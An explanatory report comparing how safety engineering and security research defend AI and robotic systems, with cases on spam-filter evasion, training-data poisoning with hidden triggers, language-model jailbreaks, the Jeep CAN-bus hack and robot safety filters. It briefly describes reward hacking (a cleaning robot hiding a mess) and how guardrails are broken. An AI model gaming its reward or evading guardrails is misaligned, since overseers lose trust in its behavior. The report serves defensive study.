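# How the division between accidents and attacks shapes the defenses built for AI systems

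## How accidents and attacks became separate problems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that steer cars, filter mail, move factory arms and write software can all fail. Some failures are accidents, in which a fault, an error or an unforeseen situation causes harm that nobody intended. Others are attacks, in which someone, whom engineers call the adversary, deliberately tries to make a system fail or do harm. If a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, the same injury could result from an accident, such as its camera fogging over, or from an attack, such as someone sending it a false command.

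Separate groups of researchers formed around accidents and attacks. Functional safety engineers work to keep machine faults from injuring people. AI safety researchers study how AI systems cause unintended harm, and machine learning security researchers study attacks on models that learn from data and how to defend against them. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, argue that safety and security evolved apart, and that managing AI risk from only one perspective misses part of the problem. If they are right, the split should show in the defenses. A method designed to prevent accidents might leave the same weakness open to an attacker, or a method designed to stop attackers might never reach the engineers who could use it to prevent accidents. But a defense can also stay within one field for sound technical reasons, and it takes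 some care to tell whether those reasons or the split explain a particular case.

### Three communities and their first problems

Functional safety is the oldest of the three. In 1979 a parts-retrieving robot at a Ford casting plant was working too slowly, so 25-year-old Robert Williams climbed into the storage rack to help. The one-ton machine kept moving, struck his head and killed him. This was reportedly the first time a robot killed a human (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023, *Robots Are Already Killing People*). His family argued in court that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $10 million (Computer History Museum, *What Happened on January 25th*).

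Engineers met such dangers with fences, with gates that stop the machine when they open, and with numerical targets for failure. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes world standards for electrical equipment, sets such targets and limits what a designer may claim. The lowest average failure probability a designer may claim for a single safety system that seldom has to act is 1 in 100,000 per demand, and the limit for a system in constant use is 1 dangerous failure in a billion hours. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe the idea of safety behind such standards as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

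Probabilities work well for worn parts and design mistakes, but it isn't obvious how to apply them to a person who wants the machine to fail, and functional safety documents have often left such attacks for others to address. The OPC Foundation, which writes communication standards for industrial equipment, limits one of its specifications to functional safety and leaves protection against malicious attacks to a separate security analysis. Standards writers have since brought the two fields closer together. CENELEC and IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020) offers guidance on applying safety and security standards jointly, and *Safety of machinery* (2023) covers malicious actions against the control systems that keep machines safe.

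*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates machine learning security to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam message past a learned filter and leave it readable. The filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, so a sender could misspell the words that counted against the message and add words that counted in its favor. This kind of attack, in which the adversary alters an input to a finished model, is called evasion. In poisoning, the adversary alters the training data, for instance by sending spam full of innocent words until the filter learns to block legitimate mail. In 2012 and 2013, security researchers recast both as optimization problems, in which a computer searches for the most damaging example, and the attacks then worked on far more complicated classifiers.

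Deep-learning researchers found the same weakness while trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change a network's answer. They expected to see altered backgrounds or shapes, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. At about the same time, Biggio was using much the same mathematics to attack malware detectors. Biggio and Roli complain that later work on deep networks independently rediscovered several things that security researchers already knew. They have a stake in who came first, but the episode does suggest how much work two groups can duplicate when they do not read each other's papers. The division in this case was between security specialists and people curious about neural networks, rather than between attacks and accidents.

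*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces AI safety to the mid-2000s and to worries about hypothetical machines more capable than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned to existing techniques and focused on accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other mistakes in building the system. The paper illustrates five research problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to work (side effects), or cover up a mess if its reward depends on seeing none (reward hacking). It has to decide which stray objects are rubbish without asking every owner (scalable oversight), and it may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting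 with mopping (safe exploration). If it learned to clean on factory floors, it may bring harsh chemicals into the office (distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use).

Nobody in these stories wants the robot to misbehave. Near the end, Amodei and colleagues list security among several related problems, along with privacy and fairness. They expected useful overlap between those topics and their own. A footnote there distinguishes attacks on a learning system from "abuse" (now more often called misuse), in which a criminal uses such a system against other people. The founding paper thus explicitly left attacks outside its scope.

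It also gave a technical reason for the distance between AI safety and older engineering. Researchers on cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment) had formally verified an aircraft collision avoidance system, proving mathematically that it met its specification. They had not focused much on modern machine learning, where such proofs are often infeasible. Four years later, the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) still described two communities under the name of AI safety: engineers who gather evidence that a real autonomous system meets its requirements, and researchers concerned with future machines smarter than humans. So the people who study accidents are themselves divided, and a defense may not carry over from one group to the other for reasons unrelated to adversaries.

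### Two meanings of safety and security

The words "safety" and "security" are also confusing. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared their meanings in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Chinese and Russian each have a single word that covers both.

Qi and colleagues compare the safety and security traditions by what each protects, what threats each assumes, how each frames its problems, and how institutions govern each, including research funding and official risk categories. Their comparison draws the boundary in two ways, which usually but not always agree. One is by cause, with safety dealing with accidents and security with attacks. The other is by what needs protecting, with safety protecting the surroundings from the system and security protecting the system from outsiders.

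| Cause | Harm to people or surroundings | Damage to the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A worn sensor lets a robot arm strike a worker | A technician's slip corrupts a model's training data |
| Attack | An intruder takes over a self-driving car and crashes it | A thief copies a company's model |

The robot arm is a safety problem and the stolen model is a security problem, whether classified by cause or by what needed protecting. The hijacked car is a security problem by cause but a safety problem by what needed protecting, because people in the street were at risk. The corrupted data is a safety problem by cause, because no adversary took part, but a security problem by what needed protecting, because the damage was to the integrity of the system's data, which security specialists regard as their responsibility.

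Lin and colleagues try to separate AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and security as resilience against intentional attacks. But they also define each by what it protects: individuals, environments and institutions for safety, and the system's data, algorithms and operations for security. A hijacked car therefore still falls under both. They accept this overlap and treat a security breach as one way a safety failure can happen.

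Current arguments about language models involve the same ambiguity. A guardrail is training, a filter or a rule that stops a model from giving or acting on certain outputs, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past it. Critics of jailbreak research point out that the bomb-making instructions it extracts are often too naive to be useful. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is worth protecting in itself. They argue that if an adversary can break it, security has failed even if the answer was useless, and that the same break will matter more in a stronger model. Both sides can be right about the same jailbreak, because the critics are counting harm to the outside world and the researchers are counting broken guardrails.

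The meaning of "AI safety" has broadened. Fearnley and Habli document its spread to systemic injustice, existential risk and mental wellbeing, and some authors now include malicious use. This report uses the term in its narrower sense, the study of harm nobody intended. That includes harm from misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims or methods its developers did not intend. The words "accident" and "attack" refer only to the cause of the harm.

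### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Behind the vocabulary lies a real mathematical difference. Let θ stand for everything a designer can choose about a system, x for a situation it may meet, and L(θ, x) for the loss, a number that grows as the outcome gets worse. Let D be the probability distribution of situations in ordinary use. To reduce accidents, a designer looks for the θ that makes the expected loss as small as possible:

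$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

An adversary does not draw situations from D. Suppose the adversary can bring about any situation in a set A. The designer now wants to limit the largest loss the adversary can force:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{x \in A}\ L(\theta, x)$$

The expected loss is an average-case measure, and the largest loss is a worst-case measure. To estimate the expected loss, engineers need good data on how often things happen, but for the largest loss they need only decide what to include in A. That decision is the core of a threat model, a statement of what can go wrong or who may attack, and with what knowledge and access. Many learning methods mix the two measures by averaging over ordinary examples after letting an imagined adversary make a bounded change to each one. Adversarial training, best known from image classifiers, is an example.

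If A includes every ordinary situation, a limit on the largest loss also limits the expected loss, but a design with a smaller largest loss can still have a higher expected loss. Suppose one design loses 1 unit in ordinary situations and 100 units in a rare situation that occurs once in 10,000 runs, while a second design always loses 5. The first design has an expected loss of about 1.01 and a largest loss of 100, and for the second both are 5. An engineer who worries about accidents can reasonably pick the first design, and one who expects an adversary can reasonably pick the second.

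Qi and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a failure that normal use triggers once in a million times, but that an attacker who controls the trigger causes every time. To use invented numbers, suppose a company's machines make 10,000 runs a day and each failure costs $100,000. In ordinary use, the company can expect one failure every 100 days, at an average cost of 10 cents per run. If it tests the machines with 100,000 ordinary runs before launch, there is a 90 percent chance that the failure won't occur. An attacker who has found the trigger can cause ten failures in an afternoon, which costs the company $1 million, as much as 1,000 days of ordinary use.

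Even a few attacks can upset the estimate. If one run in a million comes from the adversary, the total failure rate doubles. A remedy for one kind of failure can also leave the other unchanged. If engineers make the trigger a hundred times rarer in ordinary use, accidents fall by 99 percent, but attacks continue at the same rate because the adversary sets off the trigger deliberately. Requiring a password on the adversary's route stops the attack but doesn't reduce accidents. Only removing the fault, or blocking the harm it leads to, deals with both.

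A rare failure can become an attack only if the adversary knows what triggers it and can produce that trigger. The ILO Encyclopaedia, from the International Labour Organization, distinguishes between random hardware failures, such as those caused by wear, and systematic faults, such as errors in specification or design. A remote attacker can't choose when a bearing wears out. But a design error recurs under the same circumstances, so someone who can recreate them can exploit it. A model's learned errors are much like design errors in this respect.

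Security researchers have also been misled by a low attack success rate. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as hard as they could. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded with 0.025 percent of the malicious files, or 1 in 4,000, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. But that figure was for one attack, which was not the worst case because, as Biggio and Roli explain, it was suited to linear classifiers. Detectors of this kind proved vulnerable once researchers designed an attack for them that followed the direction in which the detector's output changed fastest, as Šrndić and Laskov showed a year later.

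### Misgeneralization and manipulation

Training fits a model to examples that never cover every situation, so models that agree on all the examples can still disagree elsewhere. Misgeneralization is competent but unintended behavior in situations that training did not settle. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot that has never encountered an office pet tries to wash it with soap. The robot's washing skills are intact, but it applies them to the wrong thing. A speech recognizer that was trained on clean recordings and garbles a noisy one does not fit the definition, because its behavior is not competent.

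An adversary manipulates a model by choosing inputs, training data or instructions to steer it. Often the adversary can use a flaw the model already has. Suppose someone wants to ruin a colleague's laptop and knows that a cleaning robot scrubs any unfamiliar object on the floor. They only have to leave the laptop there. If the laptop had slipped off a desk and the robot had scrubbed it, the damage would have been an accident.

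Biggio and Roli describe the general mechanism in terms of blind spots, regions where training data is scarce. A classifier can assign almost any label there without noticeably increasing its training loss, so nothing in training pushes it toward the right one. This does little harm when the inputs in use resemble the training data, as many learning methods assume. An adversary deliberately violates that assumption by choosing inputs that fall in the blind spots. An adversary can also exploit blind spots through poisoning, by planting a few training examples that decide what the model will do in a situation that honest data never covered, such as a stop sign with a particular sticker on it, while the model behaves normally everywhere else.

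A model that recognizes unfamiliar inputs, and then holds back or asks a human, could defend against both accidents and attacks. Amodei and colleagues recommended research on this defense because of distribution shift. Biggio and Roli discuss it as a defense against evasion and report a test on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognize 28 kinds of object. Rejecting inputs far from the training examples helped against small manipulations, though it caused some extra mistakes when nobody was attacking. Larger manipulations defeated it because the network's internal representation of the altered picture became indistinguishable from that of the object the adversary had chosen to imitate. People could still recognize the altered picture as laundry detergent. An adversary can therefore sometimes make a dangerous input look familiar to the model, which seldom happens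 by chance.

Some people act on purpose but mean no harm, which puts them between accident and attack. In 1984 a die-casting operator in Michigan entered a robot's working area, probably by climbing over, under or around its safety rail, and the machine pinned him against a steel pole. He died five days later. In *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, investigators judged that the rail was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against unintentional entry. The employer replaced it with a chain-link fence. Unauthorized entry also accounted for 11.2 percent of nonfatal robot injuries in a Japanese survey and 5.1 percent in a Swedish one. The operator's death was an accident, since nobody intended harm, but he had deliberately got past a barrier designed for people who wander in by mistake.

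Microsoft's chatbot Tay is harder to classify. The company shut it down after 16 hours on Twitter because it had begun to post racist and offensive remarks. Biggio and Roli count this as a real case of poisoning. Qi and colleagues use it to illustrate a gray area, in which casual users give a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. Their inputs are not a random sample of ordinary use, because they are trying to make the system fail, but they search less thoroughly than a determined adversary would. A fault that ordinary users meet once in a million runs may turn up within hours once enough people experiment with the system and share what worked.

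### Four questions for each case

The eight cases that follow come from robotics, machine learning security and AI safety, and the same four questions apply to each:

1. Who built the defense?
2. Does the same weakness also arise from the other cause?
3. Does the defense work there too?
4. What besides the division could explain why others did not adopt it?

If one community built a defense and the other left it unused, that can be evidence that the division between accidents and attacks shaped the defenses. This requires that the weakness also occur under the other community's cause of failure, and that the defense would work there with acceptable drawbacks. The evidence would be stronger if records showed that the second community treated the problem as someone else's responsibility. A gap that both communities left open because each thought the other was responsible for it would also be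 evidence, and deliberate use of misgeneralization is an obvious place to look for one.

Other answers count against the idea that the division between accidents and attacks shapes defenses. A weakness may have only one cause. A defense against one cause may also fail against the other, and then it makes sense to have two communities with separate tools. If engineers on the other side adopted a method as soon as it was practical, the boundary cannot have been much of an obstacle. Where they did not adopt it, cost, computing power, legal liability and commercial incentives may explain why. So may technical trade-offs. Qi and colleagues cite experiments in which training against an adversary reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, and others that found a trade-off between resisting adversaries and coping with natural distribution shift. A team that knows the other field well may still have good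 reason to decline such a defense.

The third question needs particular care because people disagree about what it means for a defense to "work". Security researchers tend to discard a defense once a single attack gets around it. Qi and colleagues object that the same defense may still prevent many accidents. Each case therefore needs separate assessments of how well the defense performs against accidents and against attacks. The most useful finding would be a cause-independent defense, which blocks a harmful outcome whether an accident or an attack would cause it. The chain-link fence in Michigan was a modest example.

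Qi and colleagues searched the 2023 technical report on Meta's language model Llama 2 and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with "security" never used in a discussion of the security of AI. The counts show which vocabulary the developers thought in and are a sign that they neglected security, but they don't show whether a different vocabulary would have led the developers to build anything different. To find that out, one has to look at particular defenses and at the people who did or did not use them.

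## Vehicle and robot networks: error checks that do not stop forgery

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the engine, brakes and radio. They exchange messages over a shared pair of wires, the Controller Area Network (CAN). The German supplier Bosch released CAN in 1986, and Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey of research on CAN security, that all vehicles now have it, as do many factories, aircraft and medical devices. Every unit on the wires receives every message. A message starts with a number that identifies its subject, such as wheel speed. Normally only one unit sends messages with that number, but nothing in the message proves which unit sent it.

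### The checksum and the authentication code

CAN's designers expected electrical noise to corrupt some messages, so each message carries a checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the contents. A small version with a 3-bit checksum shows how this works. The sender and receiver both know a fixed pattern of bits, here 1011. To send the message 1101, the sender adds three zeros, which gives 1101000. It lines up the pattern under the leftmost 1 and flips every bit that stands above a 1 in the pattern. It repeats this until the first four bits are all 0:

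$$1101000 \to 0110000 \to 0011100 \to 0001010 \to 0000001$$

The last three bits, 001, are the checksum, so the sender transmits 1101 001. The receiver repeats the calculation on the first four bits and compares the result with the last three. If noise changes the message to 1001 001, the receiver calculates 110, which does not match 001, and rejects the message.

CAN uses a longer pattern and a 15-bit checksum. According to *Cyclic redundancy check in CAN CC frames*, from CAN in Automation, the association of companies that make and use the network, a unit that finds a match acknowledges the message, and a unit that finds a mismatch sends an error signal. The sender then retransmits the message automatically, which Bosch (1991) listed among CAN's basic properties in its specification.

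A 15-bit checksum can take 2¹⁵ = 32,768 values. If noise scrambles a message so badly that its contents and checksum are no longer related, they will still match about once in 32,768 times. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) derive this rule for a check of any length in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

The check does much better when noise changes only a few bits, as most noise does. For messages of fixed length, CAN's check catches up to five wrong bits anywhere in the message and any burst of errors up to 15 bits long. CAN weakens this guarantee somewhat because transmitters insert extra bits to keep receivers synchronized. With certain bit patterns, two errors can then go unnoticed.

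All of these figures depend on how errors arise. Koopman and colleagues assume that wrong bits are random and independent, as they usually are when noise causes them, and warn that their results may not hold for errors that follow a pattern. A forger chooses the bits deliberately. To make the receiver accept 1001, the forger does the calculation above, gets 110 and sends 1001 110. This passes every time, because the pattern used in the calculation is public and anyone can do the arithmetic. *can-train-and-test* (2023), which presents CAN recordings for testing intrusion detectors, describes the checksum as effective only when nobody is attacking. A longer checksum would not help. CAN XL, a newer version of the network, has a 32-bit check that a scrambled message passes only about once in 4.3 billion times, but a forger can still calculate the right value.

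The usual defense against forgery is a message authentication code (MAC), another short number that the sender computes from the message, but this time with a secret key. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), from a standards partnership of car makers and suppliers, includes a version for CAN:

1. The sender joins together an identifier for the message, the contents and the current value of a 64-bit counter.
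2. It runs these and the secret key through a cryptographic algorithm and keeps the first 28 bits of the result as the code.
3. It sends the contents, the last 4 bits of the counter and the code, and then advances the counter.
4. The receiver, which has the same key, works out the full counter value, repeats the calculation and accepts the message if the codes match.

The counter prevents an attacker from successfully replaying a recorded genuine message. An attacker without the key can only guess the code, and each guess has a 1 in 268 million chance of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, one would succeed about every three days. AUTOSAR notes that the US standards institute NIST considers codes of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing, and that anything shorter needs careful judgment by a security expert.

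Lin and colleagues define safety and security by intent, and they assign the checksum to safety and the MAC to security. The checksum does fail against forgery, but a MAC also works against noise. A 28-bit MAC would let through only about one scrambled message in 268 million. However, CAN's checksum always catches a single wrong bit, which a MAC cannot guarantee. Koopman and colleagues point out that a cryptographically secure hash function, which mixes bits in much the same way as a MAC, also lacks this guarantee, although it will very rarely miss a single wrong bit. A car maker therefore has good reason to use both, and a CAN message with a MAC still carries its checksum.

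A MAC proves only that the sender had the key, so an attacker who takes over the unit that measures wheel speed can send false speeds with valid codes. Serag and colleagues describe detectors that check the content of messages instead, for instance by comparing one sensor's reading with those of others. The same comparison could reveal a broken sensor, which can also send false speeds with valid codes. But determining which readings are plausible requires a model of how the whole car behaves, and Serag and colleagues consider such models an unsolved problem.

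### The Jeep and the factory robot

In July 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed what an outsider could do to a car whose network had always been open to forged messages. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how they got in through the entertainment system of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee and remotely took control of some of its physical functions, without altering the car beforehand. According to Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they cut the transmission during a test drive for the magazine *Wired* and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

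The Jeep did have protections against faults. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, noted that the manufacturer's safety systems mitigate this type of attack but do not completely prevent it. The response came quickly. CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015) reports that the mobile carrier Sprint blocked the route the researchers had used, and that the manufacturer and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began a recall. Two years later, the manufacturer had repaired 98.6 percent of the vehicles (1,397,612 of 1,416,832), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

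The recall is evidence against a strict division between accidents and attacks. FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to owners, described the risk of unauthorized access as "a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety". The legal process that manufacturers normally use for faults such as defective airbags worked just as well for a security vulnerability in a radio's software. But the repair reprogrammed only the radio, which closed one way into the car but did not help the brakes distinguish a genuine message from a forged one.

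Industrial robots had a similar weakness. In 2017 Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues reported in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* that an attacker on the network could take complete control of the computer that drives a widely used robot arm. In one experiment they made the arm stray from a straight line by less than 2 millimeters, which can be enough to ruin a workpiece. In another they made the operator's handheld screen show that the motors were off and the robot was in manual mode, while the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. A worker who believed the screen might walk up to a machine that was about to move. They also prepared settings that would have driven the arm past its physical limits, but showed them to a technician instead of running them, because they could not risk destroying the robot.

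Robot makers traditionally kept people safe with cages and hardwired circuits, which a remote attacker cannot rewrite. Quarta and colleagues observed that makers were moving safety functions into software and selling robots designed to work beside people without a cage. In some controllers, even the switch between manual and automatic mode was purely software. Each change makes the robot more flexible but removes a barrier against both accidents and attacks. The manufacturer, ABB, welcomed the researchers' suggestions and began work on a response plan, according to *Rogue Robots* (2017), an account of the same project.

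### Were the networks simply closed?

CAN's lack of authentication has a simple explanation unrelated to the separation between research communities. Work on CAN began in 1983, when cyberattacks were of no concern, according to *Automated Fuzzing of Automotive Control Units* (2021). An attacker at that time would have had to reach the wires inside the car, and anyone who could do that could also cut a brake line.

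Authentication would also have taken up message space or added traffic. A CAN message holds at most 64 bits of content. AUTOSAR's short authentication code and counter bits take up half of that, and a 64-bit code would leave no room for data. The sender could put the code in a second message, but *CANTO* (2019), which proposes hiding the code in message timing instead, points out that doing this for every message doubles the traffic. *Cyberattacks and Countermeasures For In-Vehicle Networks* (2020) warns that longer waits for messages could make the car less safe. So for a closed network the checksum was the right choice, and a security specialist on the design team would probably have agreed.

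This explanation is weaker for the years after cars went online. Researchers had been injecting messages into cars' networks since 2010, and CERT/CC points to a 2011 paper that reported successful remote experiments. Valasek and Miller recall that critics widely dismissed such work by arguing that an attacker would need close physical access. The Jeep they took over was a 2014 model. By then, the assumption that the network was closed had been false for at least three years, but people still used it as an argument.

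Still, the car industry had started to respond before the Jeep recall. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2022) dates its first release to October 31, 2014, nine months earlier. Car makers take years to develop a model, so a gap of three or four years between a published attack and an agreed specification could be ordinary engineering delay. According to *Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020), NHTSA now recommends MACs as well, which means a regulator whose main work is preventing accidents has endorsed a defense against attackers.

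CAN FD, a successor to CAN, allows messages of 64 bytes, eight times as many as before, so a 64-bit MAC would take up only an eighth of the space. Its designers lengthened the checksum to 17 or 21 bits and fixed the weakness that the extra timing bits had caused. These changes improve protection against noise but do not hinder forgery. Serag and colleagues compared CAN FD, CAN XL and a form of Ethernet for cars with the original network, and found that most causes of CAN's insecurity carry over. They trace most of these causes to features that any shared wire or any vehicle would have, such as the fact that every unit can receive every message. Technical limits therefore explain part of the remaining insecurity, and they would apply even if safety and security engineers worked together.

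The closed-network explanation is less convincing for robots. Quarta and colleagues point out that international standards provided for connecting robots for programming and maintenance. Those standards specified stopping functions, speed limits and emergency stops, but none explicitly accounted for an attacker. Over about two weeks, the researchers found 28 industrial automation devices from major robot makers that anyone could reach over the internet. They also noticed that most research on the operating systems in such machines dealt with timing, efficiency and safety rather than security. In a survey of robotics specialists, more than half of respondents did not consider a cyberattack a realistic threat, and 76 percent had never had a professional security assessment. Only 20 of the 50 people approached answered, so the percentages are rough. Still, the standards, the research and the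 survey all suggest that people connected robots to networks while planning only for faults.

### Separate standards for faults and attacks

Standards for cars also dealt with faults first. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, on the functional safety of vehicle electronics, in 2011. ISO and the engineering association SAE International published the corresponding standard for attacks, ISO/SAE 21434, in 2021.

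ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 assess risk differently. Suppose a team is assessing unintended full braking on a highway. Under ISO 26262, the team rates how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and how easily the driver could keep control. It uses these ratings to assign one of four safety levels, from A to D, with D the most demanding, or to conclude that ordinary quality management is enough. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the team also rates the damage, which can include financial loss and loss of privacy as well as injury, but then it rates how feasible an attack would be, for example from the time, expertise, knowledge and equipment an attacker would need.

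These methods reflect the difference between expected and worst-case loss. How often a car drives on a highway matters a great deal for a random brake fault, because a fault in a parking lot will probably do little harm. It matters much less for an attack, because the attacker can wait until the car is on a highway. A single rating could not reflect both facts, which is a good technical reason to have two methods, though not for a ten-year gap between them.

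The standards are also partly connected. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between their functional safety and cybersecurity teams, and ISO/SAE 21434 takes its injury scale from ISO 26262. If the teams talk, an engineer who finds that a false braking command could kill someone can tell a colleague who knows how an outsider might send one.

Security requirements came later for robots than for cars. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, remained in force until ISO replaced it in 2025. ISO's summary of the changes lists new requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. The standard therefore covers an attack that makes the arm hit someone, but not the theft of a factory's production data. Its scope depends on what needs protecting rather than on the cause of the harm, as is increasingly true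 of rules for medical devices. Quarta and colleagues called for robot security standards in 2017, and noted then that standards bodies were already paying more attention to security in cars.

### Starting from the unsafe outcome

Some researchers wanted to analyze accidents and attacks together. In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), William Young and Nancy Leveson argued that security specialists concentrate too much on threats and too little on the harmful outcomes they want to prevent. STPA-Sec is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Leveson had already developed for analyzing accidents. Analysts first agree on the losses they cannot accept and the system states that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system. Next they list the control actions, such as "start" or "stop",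 and work out when each would be dangerous if given, left out, badly timed or applied for too long. They look for possible causes last, including both mistakes and deliberate interference.

Take a robot arm behind a fence with a gate. The loss to prevent is an injury to a worker, and the dangerous state is an arm that moves while someone is within reach. A short analysis might begin like this:

| Control action | When it is dangerous | A possible fault | A possible attack |
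|---|---|---|---|
| Start automatic motion | Someone is inside the fence | The gate sensor sticks and reports "closed" | An intruder on the network sends the command |
| Raise the speed limit | Someone is working beside the arm | A technician loads the wrong settings | An intruder changes the settings |
| Stop | It arrives late or not at all | A cable breaks | An intruder blocks the message |

A MAC on the start command would stop an intruder who lacks the key, but it would not help when the gate sensor sticks. A more reliable sensor would reduce accidents but would not stop the intruder. A switch on the gate that cuts power to the motors without going through the controller would stop the arm in both cases. The switch is a cause-independent defense, as is a safety filter that checks each motion before the robot carries it out. For the third row of the table, engineers can build the arm to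 stop whenever it loses a steady "safe to move" signal. The arm would then stop if a cable broke or an intruder blocked messages, but an intruder who can forge the signal could still keep it moving.

Joint analysis can also expose a mistake that neither team would notice alone. Suppose each of two gate sensors fails once in 1,000 openings. If the failures are independent, both sensors will fail together once in a million openings, which may satisfy a safety engineer. But if both report through the same software, an intruder who controls that software can falsify both at once, so the second sensor adds almost no protection against the attack. Wiring one sensor separately would restore some protection.

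There is little evidence that STPA-Sec works better than separate analyses. Christoph Schmittner, Zhendong Ma and Peter Puschner (2016), in *Limitation and Improvement of STPA-Sec for Safety and Security Co-analysis*, applied it to the battery management system of a hybrid car. They found several limitations in its security analysis and proposed changes that helped them identify more high-level attack scenarios. Ivo Friedberg and colleagues (2017), in *STPA-SafeSec*, developed another version and applied it to part of a power grid, where it helped them trace how security weaknesses could affect physical safety. Both were case studies by researchers proposing their own methods. To find out whether joint analysis prevents more harm, researchers would need to give the same system to several teams, some analyzing safety and security together and others separately, and compare what they missed.

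### When safety and security conflict

One defense may not suit both accidents and attacks, even when they are listed together. For example, a safety engineer wants an electrically locked office door to unlock when the power fails, so that people can escape a fire. A security engineer wants it to stay locked, because otherwise a burglar could open it by cutting the power. Builders often solve this with a door that always opens from the inside but needs a key from the outside, which works because the safety engineer is concerned with people leaving and the security engineer with people entering. But this solution does not help firefighters who need to get in, or a prison, where the lock is meant to keep people in.

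A robot's emergency stop allows a similar compromise. Anyone should be able to press it without a password, since someone could lose an arm during a delay of a few seconds. This lets a prankster halt production, which is expensive but seldom dangerous. Restarting the robot is the dangerous step, so the factory can require authorization for that.

Brakes are harder because neither obeying nor ignoring a braking message with an invalid code is always safe. Obeying it could cause a crash if it is forged, and ignoring it could cause one if it is genuine but the sender's counter has fallen out of step with the receiver's. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* examined the CAN version of AUTOSAR's method with such safety constraints in mind and proposed a change that gets the counters back in step faster. AUTOSAR also lets designers include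 an override that accepts messages even when they fail authentication. The override can keep a car working through a fault, but it leaves the car unprotected from forged messages while it is on.

CAN's own protection against faulty units involves the same conflict. Each unit keeps an error count and adds 8 for each transmission error. If the count passes 255, which takes 32 errors in a row, the unit disconnects itself so that it cannot disrupt the others. But an attacker can make a healthy unit disconnect by deliberately causing errors. Some security researchers have proposed using the same mechanism to force units that send malicious messages off the network. Serag and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous when the unit also does essential work. For example, if an attacker uses the brake unit to disrupt the entertainment system, disconnecting the brake unit would be worse than the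 attack.

Few papers on CAN security focus on availability, which means that units can send and receive messages when they need to. Of the 107 papers with defenses that Serag and colleagues reviewed, 88 mainly protect messages from forgery and alteration, and only five mainly protect availability. The reviewers found no effective defense against any of the four attacks on availability that target the part of CAN that enforces its rules, although all four are easy to reproduce. Accidents also threaten availability. Engineers have long worried about the "babbling idiot", a faulty unit that transmits constantly and keeps the others from sending.

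A small guardian device between each unit and the shared wires could address both problems by disconnecting a unit that breaks the rules, whether a fault or an attacker is responsible. Car makers would have to pay for extra hardware at every unit, and designers would still have to decide what the guardian should do when the unit breaking the rules controls the brakes.

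## Robot safety filters: blocking a dangerous motion whatever its cause

Robot engineers can judge a command by the motion it would produce, rather than by which unit sent it and whether it followed the network's rules. A runtime safety filter is a small, trusted program that sits between a complex controller and the motors. It checks each command, then passes it on, alters it or replaces it with a safe one.

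The complex controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety filters, opens with this rescue. The system acted because it predicted a collision with the ground, and it would have made the same prediction if the pilot had been awake and confused.

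In mathematical terms, a filter is a function of two things: the state of the machine, x, and the command the controller asks for, u_des. Its output is the command the motors receive:

$$u_{\text{act}} = F(x, u_{\text{des}})$$

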